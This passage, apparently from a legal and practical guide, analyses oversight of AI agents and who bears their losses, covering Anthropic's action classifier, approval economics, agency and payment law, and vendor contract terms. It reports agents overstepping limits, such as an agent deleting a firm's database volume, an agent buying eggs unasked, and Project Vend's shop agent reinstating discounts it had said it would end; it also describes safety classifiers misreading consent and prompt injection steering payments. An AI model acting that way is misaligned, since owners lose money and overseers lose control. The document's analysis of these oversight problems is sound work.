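The classifier also makes mistakes about consent. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

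In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans, so for many users a classifier now checks actions that a person used to check. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice makes sense only if those reviewers are more careful than most of the 1,053 testers were.

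### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except those from Anthropic's study. A firm's agent takes 10,000 actions a year. Five are destructive, each costing the firm $200,000, so with no check the expected loss is 5 × $200,000 = $1,000,000 a year.

If a person reviews all 10,000 actions and catches half of the destructive ones, 2.5 get through in an average year. The expected loss is 2.5 × $200,000 = $500,000.

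Now suppose a classifier flags 100 actions for approval, including four of the five destructive ones. With more time for each action, the reviewer catches 90% of those four on average. The expected number of destructive actions that go ahead is therefore 1.4, made up of 0.4 flagged and one unflagged, and the expected loss is 1.4 × $200,000 = $280,000. Review time also falls from about 167 hours (10,000 approvals at one minute each) to just over eight (100 approvals at five minutes each).

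Even here, 96 of the 100 flagged actions are harmless, so this excellent reviewer would approve about 96% of requests, nearly the same as the 97% that Anthropic reports for its users. An owner therefore can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by the approval rate. Occasionally inserting a harmless test prompt, as Anthropic's vendor did, would be more informative.

The advantage of flagging depends heavily on the 90%. Let *q* be the share of destructive actions that the reviewer catches when reviewing every action, and *p* the share caught among the flagged ones. Reviewing every action lets 5 − 5*q* destructive actions through, and reviewing only flagged actions lets 5 − 4*p* through, so flagging is better only when *p* is more than 1.25 times *q*. If *q* is 50%, *p* must be more than 62.5%.

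If the firm's reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch 5% when they must approve everything, for an expected loss of $950,000, and 17% when they see only a few prompts, for an expected loss of $864,000. Flagging would still reduce the expected loss, but by $86,000 instead of $220,000. The 90% figure therefore depends on clear and infrequent questions making people far more careful, which is plausible, but Anthropic's study didn't test this.

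Soft delete changes the comparison more. Suppose it lets the firm undo 80% of the destructive actions that get through, at $5,000 each. The average cost of such an action then falls from $200,000 to 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $44,000.

| Arrangement | Destructive actions that get through | Expected loss | Expected loss with soft delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | $1,000,000 | $220,000 |
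| Approval of all 10,000 actions, half caught | 2.5 | $500,000 | $110,000 |
| Approval of 100 flagged actions, 90% of four caught | 1.4 | $280,000 | $61,600 |

On these assumptions, soft delete without approval ($220,000) is better than flagged approval without soft delete ($280,000). If the destructive actions were mostly payments or leaks, soft delete would undo few of them and the firm would need approval much more.

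### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of its own software, which had legitimate access to the stock market. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm's order router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is nearly 1,500 orders a second, far too many for a person to approve one by one.

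The router contained a function that Knight no longer used, and a 2005 code change had made it defective. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered that function. It couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

A person could have checked the installation, which was a single event and not especially urgent. But WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that Knight didn't require a second technician to review it.

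Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An owner who relies on notifications from an agent should therefore assign somebody to read them, and should make sure that trading, payments or deletions stop if nobody replies.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, deals with the speed problem by requiring automatic limits. The SEC said at the time that brokers with direct access to a market must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistaken. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards. For later review, the SEC said, surveillance staff must also receive reports immediately after trades.

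Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's criticisms included the lack of a control comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also not linked the account accumulating unwanted shares to automated limits on the firm's total exposure.

The same division of labour would suit an agent that pays invoices. A fixed daily limit can stop a runaway series of payments within seconds, and a person can approve any change to the limit. The owner has to base the limit on its own finances. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, gives as one example of poor practice firms that let an exchange or trading venue set their thresholds. An owner who accepts an agent vendor's default limits without checking them makes much the same mistake.

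### Who has a legal duty to provide oversight

The market access rule applies to brokers. The most detailed duties for AI systems are in the EU's AI Act, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. A coding agent that maintains a booking database would not usually count as high-risk.

Article 14 mainly places duties on providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed and put them on the market. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is close to the problem Anthropic's testers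 had.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that assigned it to an untrained receptionist with no power to stop the system would breach the article, even if the provider had built a well-designed stop button.

Neither article is binding yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Neither generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 is also meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is not designed for an owner who has lost a database.

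Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, addresses the owner's problem more directly. It advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to define the points at which an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. It also advises them to train the people who approve these actions and to check regularly that the oversight works.

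The Singapore framework is voluntary, and neither it nor the AI Act would require an owner such as PocketOS to have a person approve the deletion of a volume. A court could still decide that leaving out the check was careless.

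## Whether the owner is bound by the agent's purchases and promises

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked OpenAI's agent to find cheap eggs and it had spent $31 on a dozen without checking with him. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites his column as an example of an old problem in distance selling, how to handle erroneous purchases. The agent didn't destroy or leak anything, but if the sale binds the owner, the owner still loses the money. An owner can also lose money when a selling agent offers a customer half price, if the offer is binding.

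### How a human agent binds a principal

American courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. In the Restatement, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. An agent's deal can bind the principal in three main ways.

Actual authority exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and named no price, but probably would not have had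 authority to charter a plane.

Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes, and the belief has to come from something the principal did. Suppose a dental clinic has let its manager order supplies for years but has privately told her not to spend more than $500 at a time. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably hold the clinic to a $3,000 order. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a US law firm, expects customers to make the same argument about an AI agent that a business puts on its website.

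A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards with knowledge of the facts, for instance by keeping the goods. An owner who discovers an unwanted purchase should therefore object quickly and leave the goods unused. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) adds that a customer who had the chance to correct an order before it became final, and didn't, has arguably adopted it. Some owners choose to accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a company chief who honoured the wrong prices that the company's software had quoted.

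### Why the software is not the agent

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because the relationship requires two persons who both consent, and a program can't consent. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way its user didn't foresee, the user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

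Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz nevertheless expects courts to ask whether the owner authorised what the software did, using the usual categories of authority. This approach often gives the same answer as treating the software as a tool. The answers differ when the agent goes beyond its instructions and the owner has done nothing to suggest it had authority to do so. A principal can argue that a human agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, so there is no contract. If the software is only a tool, the order is the owner's own act, and the owner needs another ground for avoiding the contract, usually mistake.

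The owner also cannot recover its losses from an AI agent as it could from a human one. A human agent must act loyally, carefully and within the authority given. If the clinic's manager ignores her limit and pays $3,000 for gloves worth $1,000, the clinic may have to pay the supplier, but it can claim the $2,000 from her. Desai and Riedl list other consequences for human agents, including lost pay, no reimbursement and, for disloyalty, punitive damages. Software has no legal duties and no assets, so the clinic could claim only against a company, which may not have made the promises that the manager made.

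When a human agent claims authority they don't have and the principal is not bound by the contract, the other party can usually sue the agent personally. A supplier that dealt with software cannot sue the software, which gives a court a reason to hold the owner to the deal.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* argues that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement may also fail to control AI agents that work at great speed and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They agree that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software, but note that an online purchase also depends on the seller's system, and that programmers can make software follow checks that a human agent could ignore. This is a good argument for better checkout systems, but it doesn't help an owner whose purchase has already gone through.

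### What US statutes say about automated deals

Two American laws confirm that software can form a contract. One, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act doesn't define when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

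The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form, goes further. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments count the acts of a person's software as the person's own. The drafters had stock-ordering programs in mind, but they foresaw that software might act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

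Section 10 lets people undo some mistaken transactions, but commentators disagree about how broadly it applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it as letting people avoid transactions made by their AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School likewise recommends that companies offering shopping agents let customers review a purchase before it is made, partly because customers could otherwise reverse it.

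The section, as in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The typical case is somebody who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. If Fowler's agent buys eggs he didn't ask for, the purchase falls outside that wording, because the error was made by his own agent and not by him. According to the drafters' comment, a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error", which the general law of mistake governs unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors.

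The argument for the wide reading is stronger when a company runs the shopping agent on its own servers. The customer is then arguably dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and a customer who mistypes an instruction to it has made an error. But that other person is the company, not the shop, so section 10 might release the customer from an obligation to the company without cancelling the shop's sale.

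Even where the section applies, it protects only individuals, so a firm such as PocketOS couldn't use it. The individual must also notify the other side promptly, return or destroy, as instructed, what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't agree to remove this protection.

That leaves most owners with the ordinary law of mistake, which gives them less protection. In the US, if only one party was mistaken about a basic assumption, that party can usually cancel only if the mistake had a serious effect and the party didn't bear the risk of it. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An owner who uses an agent knowing that it sometimes misreads prices may well bear the risk of that mistake.

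### When the other side should have noticed

Singapore's highest court dealt with mistaken automated trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when the software couldn't get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the exchange's outside price data. Quoine's system then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

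The exchange, Quoine, argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known about it. But no person was involved on either side when the trades took place. The majority held that the court should look at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had set the price as a precaution and did not expect to profit from anyone's mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

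The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A programmer had chosen the number 10, so the court could ask why. Nobody chooses the price that a language model offers during a negotiation, and the people who trained the model don't know of the buyer. The judgment doesn't settle whose knowledge would count in that case. The safest lesson for an owner from *Quoine* is that an absurd price alone may not be enough to cancel a deal.

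In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It becomes law only where a country enacts it. The text and its accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) both cover systems that behave unpredictably.

Article 7 attributes a system's action first according to any procedure the parties have agreed, and otherwise to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected result doesn't change this. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the dental clinic's case, where a freelance engineer working for an IT firm runs the agent, different factors could identify different parties as the user. Attribution doesn't decide who ultimately bears the loss, and the Model Law doesn't affect any claim the user has against the system's supplier.

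Article 8, which countries may leave out, would give owners some relief. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected

Suppose the clinic's agent orders 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100. A supplier that has sold the clinic 100 boxes every month should probably have noticed the mistake. A new supplier that sells to hospitals might have had no reason to, and the clinic would have to rely on other law. The first condition may also become harder to meet as AI agents' failures become better known, because an owner can hardly call a widely reported kind of mistake unforeseeable. According to the guide, the article also covers interference by third parties, so it could help an owner whose agent fell for a prompt injection, but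 only if the seller had reason to suspect a problem.

Regular trading partners can agree on their own rule for when an agent's purchases and promises bind its owner. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute, which hasn't yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

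### Promises to customers

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

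Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. California has since barred a similar argument. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't plead that the system caused the harm autonomously.

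The tribunal in *Moffatt* found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It didn't rule that every chatbot's promise is a contract, though the case is often cited as if it had. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. The case is good evidence that owners can't deny responsibility for their software, but it gives little guidance on when the software's offers are binding.

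The principle applies only if the other party reasonably relied on what the agent said. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a large Chevrolet for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and no court considered the matter. The visitor would have had trouble showing that he believed the offer, since he had told the chatbot what to say. An owner faces more risk when an agent makes a plausible mistake, such as offering a 20% discount that the firm ended last month.

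### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how an agent can lose money through sales that its owner has permitted. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

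The largest drop followed the agent's purchase of a batch of tungsten cubes, a novelty item that one employee had requested. The agent priced them below cost. Customers also talked it into issuing discount codes and giving items away. It offered Anthropic's staff 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, the agent announced it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

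No access control could have identified these sales as wrong, because setting prices was the agent's job. A customer who pays the price on the screen has an ordinary contract. The owner's best legal argument would be against the customers who had pleaded for discounts. If they knew the shop was supposed to make money and that no sensible shopkeeper would agree, they may have had reason to know the owner didn't want the deal. But people are allowed to haggle, and a foolish price isn't necessarily a mistake in the legal sense. A human shopkeeper who behaved like this could lose the job and might owe the owner compensation for carelessness.

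The sums were small and the customers were colleagues, so the experiment can't show what a commercial shop would lose. A minimum price would have prevented the sales below cost, just as a payment limit caps what an agent can spend, but it wouldn't have prevented every bad promise. In a follow-up that Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had largely stopped the weekly losses, but the agents were still willing to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

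### Getting the payment back

An owner may be able to recover money from a bank or card issuer without proving that the sale was invalid, if the payment was "unauthorised". Payment laws define that term differently.

| Payment | When it is unauthorised | Difficulty when an agent overspends |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bank transfer or debit card (Regulation E) | Another person initiated it without actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit | A person to whom the consumer gave the means of access is generally excluded |
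| US credit card (Truth in Lending Act) | Another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Handing over the card for one purchase may create apparent authority for others |
| US business bank transfer (Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code) | The customer didn't authorise it, and the bank can't rely on an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure | A valid credential will usually satisfy the procedure |
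| EU or UK payment | The payer didn't consent in the way agreed with the payment provider | The agent may have given consent in exactly that way |

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer (*12 C.F.R. Part 205*, since renumbered) excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, currently defines an access device as a card, code or "other means of access" to the account. A banking password clearly qualifies, and a token that lets software move money probably does too.

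The official commentary, in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, covers the case of a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker and authorises certain transfers. If that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until the bank has been told to stop. The consumer seems to be liable in the same way when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

The exclusion covers only a "person", and software isn't one, so a consumer could reply that it doesn't apply to an agent. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the consumer to initiate it. If the agent is merely the consumer's tool, the bank can answer that the consumer initiated the transfer. If the company running the agent initiated it, the bank can answer that the consumer gave that company the means of access. A consumer who received the goods, as Fowler received his eggs, may also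 have benefited from the transfer, which would defeat the claim separately.

The consumer has a better case if the agent used a card or token that nobody gave it, as the PocketOS agent did with a key for a cloud host. The case is also better if an outsider obtained the banking password by fraud, because the commentary treats the outsider's transfers as unauthorised. A prompt injection is harder to classify, since the outsider never holds the password and the consumer's own agent sends the money. An amendment proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add "fraudulently induced" transfers to the statute, which might help the victim of an injection but not somebody whose agent bought the wrong thing.

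A consumer who wants to stop an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as disconnect the software. Under the US federal regulation published on eCFR, notice counts once the consumer has taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives it. A bank's contract can't make the consumer liable for more than the regulation allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

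In the EU and UK, liability depends mainly on whether the payer consented to the transaction. The rules have no equivalent of the American exclusion for furnished access, and a record that someone used the right credentials doesn't by itself prove consent. If a payment was unauthorised, the provider normally has to refund the payer promptly, minus at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. But a payer who was grossly negligent with the credentials can lose the whole amount, and a provider might argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent. Larger businesses can also contract out of much of this protection.

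European law helps more before the payment. Many online payments require strong customer authentication, in which the payer approves a specific amount and recipient, often on a phone. A person therefore has to approve the payment, unless an exemption applies, as it can for small sums, or the agent can read the approval code itself. Since October 2024, Britain has required refunds for people who are tricked into making bank transfers, but the rule covers only fraud, so an agent's mistake doesn't qualify.

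No regulator seems to have settled how these rules apply to AI agents. State of AI, an online publication, says that no court has ruled on the exclusion in Regulation E and that the US Federal Trade Commission's March 2026 policy statement on AI doesn't address refunds for agents' purchases. Backbase's *AI in banking* also calls the question unresolved. Neither is strong authority, since State of AI is a secondary source and Backbase sells software to banks, but their account fits the text of the rules.

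The card networks Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme for agent payments in April 2025 that replaces the card number with a token for the agent. The token makes it easier to see that an agent made the purchase and to limit what the agent can spend. State of AI reports that American Express has launched a purchase protection scheme for agents. Such a scheme could cover losses that the law doesn't, but the owner's rights depend on its terms, which the company can usually change.

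The owner will also need evidence, and the prompt and approval record matter as much here as they do after a deletion. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that mistaken purchases, unwanted renewals and wrong products will cause the first big disputes. It warns that a company may know its agent behaved sensibly but be unable to prove that the user authorised the result.

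### Whether the vendor can be the agent

Although software can't be a legal agent, the company behind it can. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the owner of a shopping agent might persuade a court that the company operating it was acting as the owner's legal agent. The company would then owe the owner duties of loyalty and care, which software can't owe. The court would consider, among other things, how the owner set up the shopping agent and what terms they accepted. A company that only sells a program for people to run on their own computers is unlikely to count as their legal agent.

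*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the decision most often cited for treating an AI vendor as an agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and claimed that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates.

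The court was deciding whether the claims could go forward, so it assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. It was also interpreting discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes the court as reasoning that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent, but the party that could be held liable was Workday, the company. Mobley was an outsider suing the vendor, so the case doesn't establish that an employer could recover its own losses from Workday or that a vendor owes its customers a duty of loyalty. An owner can cite it for the narrower point that a software vendor can be an agent when a customer has handed it a real decision.

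A later appeal decision goes somewhat the other way. Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal computer-hacking statute over a shopping assistant that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts. Wu reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order against Perplexity because, on the evidence so far, the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The assistant ran in the browser on the user's machine. If courts reason the same way about purchases, a vendor will argue that the customer made the purchase. But the ruling concerned access under one statute, and the judges did not decide what would happen if the vendor had more control, as it may when the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

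Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. A vendor carrying out the user's request would share the user's right of access, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes. Wu applies this test only to the hacking statute, but it is based on the duty of loyalty, and an owner could use similar reasoning against a vendor. Suppose a shopping agent keeps choosing a more expensive supplier because the supplier pays the vendor a commission. If the vendor is the owner's legal agent, this is a clear breach of loyalty. If the agent chooses that supplier because it misread a price, the owner has to argue carelessness instead.

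A vendor's terms of service can affect whether the owner is bound. Stern and Greenwood have seen terms that expressly create an agency relationship. They suggest that other companies may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding.

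## Reading the contracts and the insurance

An owner whose agent has deleted a database will probably first try to recover the loss from the company that sold the agent, but that company's terms usually make the customer bear it. How much the owner can recover depends on who signed each contract, what it excludes, and whether an insurer covers a loss that involved no intruder.

### Following the chain

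The dental clinic has a contract with its IT firm, and the IT firm has one with the coding-tool company, which buys access to a model from the model developer. The database host has a contract with whoever opened the account, which could be the clinic or the IT firm. A party can generally sue for breach only under a contract it made itself, so the clinic would claim against the IT firm, the IT firm against the coding-tool company, and the coding-tool company against the model developer. If the IT firm is liable to the clinic for up to $500,000, but the coding-tool company is liable to the IT firm for no more than a year's fees, the IT firm bears most of the loss.

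The terms also depend on the type of account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API keys and other business offerings. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover products for individuals, such as Claude Pro, even if someone uses them for a company. If an engineer runs an agent on a personal subscription, much weaker terms may therefore apply in a business dispute.

The version of the terms that applies is normally the one in force when the loss occurred. Anthropic, for example, doesn't apply changes to its business terms retroactively. Companies change these documents often, so it helps to save copies on the day of the incident.

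### Who answers for the agent's actions

Anthropic's business terms, as they stood on 23 November 2026, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". The customer must also decide whether the output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Cognition, which also sells coding agents, uses almost the same words in its *Enterprise Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the effective date of Anthropic's terms as 17 June 2025.

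Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also acknowledges that Actions may not "operate as you intended".

The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for the actions agents take for them. Users must set limits, review what the agent does, and provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. They are also responsible for the agent's purchases and must raise any errors with their bank or payment provider, so someone like Geoffrey Fowler would have to rely on the payment rules.

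Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* is the business contract for Cursor, the tool PocketOS used. The version of 12 November 2026 makes a customer who enables automatic code execution "solely responsible for any impact", including data loss. The *Terms of Service*, for users without a business agreement, contain the same clause.

The clause applies only if the customer enabled a feature that runs code without manual review or confirmation. If PocketOS had left approval on and a bug let the agent skip it, PocketOS could argue that it never accepted this risk. Investigators therefore need the approval settings to determine whether the clause applies, as well as to find the cause. But Anysphere also makes customers responsible for evaluating the risks of any suggestion they use. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates a similar clause in the terms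 for individual users to 19 June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion.

Cloud hosts have started to write agents into their terms too. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) described its June changes as clarifying "shared responsibility" when an AI acts on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's or someone else's. But most of the responsibility seems to fall on the customer. According to ConductAtlas's summary, customers are bound by what these tools do, must configure and monitor them, and must pay for any Vercel services the tools use, while Vercel accepts no responsibility for any resulting loss.

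An owner can still argue that being responsible for an agent's actions doesn't mean giving up claims about a defective product. A van hire firm, for example, can make its customer responsible for the driving and still be at fault if the brakes are defective. Vendors therefore rely more on clauses that limit their warranties and liability.

### What the vendors promise

Anthropic's business terms contain no warranty, or contractual promise, about performance. The company provides its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate or free of errors.

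In the 1 May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI promises that the services will conform to their documentation "in all material respects". Anysphere makes a similar promise. An owner's best claim for breach of contract rests on this promise, because documentation often describes safety features. If PocketOS had switched on the "Destructive Guardrails" that Crane found in Cursor's documentation, and they had failed to stop a command they were supposed to stop, PocketOS could argue that the product did not perform as described. The argument would be much weaker if the guardrails were off or the documentation described them as fallible.

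Neither OpenAI nor Anysphere extends its promise to beta services, and both exclude all liability for them. Vendors often release new agent features as previews, so an owner should check how the vendor labelled the feature on the day of the loss.

### Lost data and the liability cap

Lawyers distinguish direct loss, which follows naturally from a breach, from consequential loss, which depends more on the customer's circumstances. For the clinic, the cost of rebuilding the bookings database might be direct loss, and the profit lost when patients went elsewhere might be consequential. Vendors usually exclude liability for consequential loss and cap their liability for the rest.

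The exclusions are similar but differ on lost data. Anysphere excludes loss of data "whether direct or indirect", so a customer has little basis for claiming it. Anthropic excludes consequential and indirect damages, "including" lost data. A customer could argue that this covers lost data only when the loss is indirect, and that the cost of rebuilding a database is a direct loss, still recoverable up to the cap. Anthropic would answer that the clause classes all lost data as indirect. Courts often interpret ambiguous terms against the party that drafted the contract, but under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter.

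OpenAI's exclusion of indirect damages lists lost profits but not lost data, which is better for a customer claiming restoration costs. The exclusion was still the same in a copy of the agreement that ConductAtlas captured on 19 August 2026.

Anysphere also makes customers responsible for backing up their data. That clause covers only data the customer submits to Anysphere's service, so it may not apply to a database at Railway. The general exclusion of liability for lost data is not limited to data submitted to the service.

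The caps are lower for consumers. The table includes the figure that ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* gives for OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January. OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Terms | Liability cap | Does gross negligence lift it? |
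|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | No exception |
| OpenAI, business | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Yes, and it lifts the exclusion of indirect loss too |
| Anysphere, business | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Yes, but the exclusion of lost data remains |
| Anthropic, consumer | The greater of six months' payments and $100 | No exception |
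| Anysphere, individual | The greater of six months' payments and $100 | No exception |
| OpenAI, consumer | The greater of 12 months' payments and $100 | Depends on the applicable law |

A liability cap based on fees does not reflect the damage an agent can do. If a subscription costs $40 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees is $480, whether the agent can access a test folder or a hospital's records.

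Goryachev (2026) writes in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees, citing *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, published that report on 24 March 2026 with MIT and Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability cover. Gallagher Re and Testudo benefit if companies feel underinsured, but the three business contracts in the table support the claim about the cap.

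The exclusions apply before the cap, so on many claims a customer with a $100,000 licence will get back less than $100,000. A customer whose only loss is excluded gets nothing, however high the cap is. Goryachev adds that a customer with a $100,000 licence can never get back more than that amount, but gross negligence or local law may remove the cap.

### Why an intellectual property indemnity doesn't help

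An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss. In these contracts, the vendor promises to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment if an outsider claims that the service or its output infringes a copyright, patent or similar right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all offer this indemnity to business customers. It is valuable partly because the liability cap doesn't apply to it.

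A deleted database meets neither condition. The owner has lost its own property, so there is no outside claimant, and nobody has alleged infringement. If PocketOS's rental firms had sued it over their missing bookings, that would have been an outside claim, but not one about intellectual property.

*Agentic AI* (February 2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, says that standard indemnities in contracts for AI agents don't usually cover what an agent does or fails to do. It gives a coding agent deleting a database as an example of a loss that many contracts exclude. The customer would be in much the same position if an agent wrongly approved a supplier payment or mispriced a product.

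Customers also indemnify the AI companies. OpenAI's business customers must cover claims by outsiders related to any application they build on its services. Anthropic's consumer terms are broader, and require users to cover losses related to their use of the service or to the service's actions. If the clinic's patients sued Anthropic because an engineer's agent had leaked their records, Anthropic could ask the engineer to pay for its defence.

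### When a cap may fail

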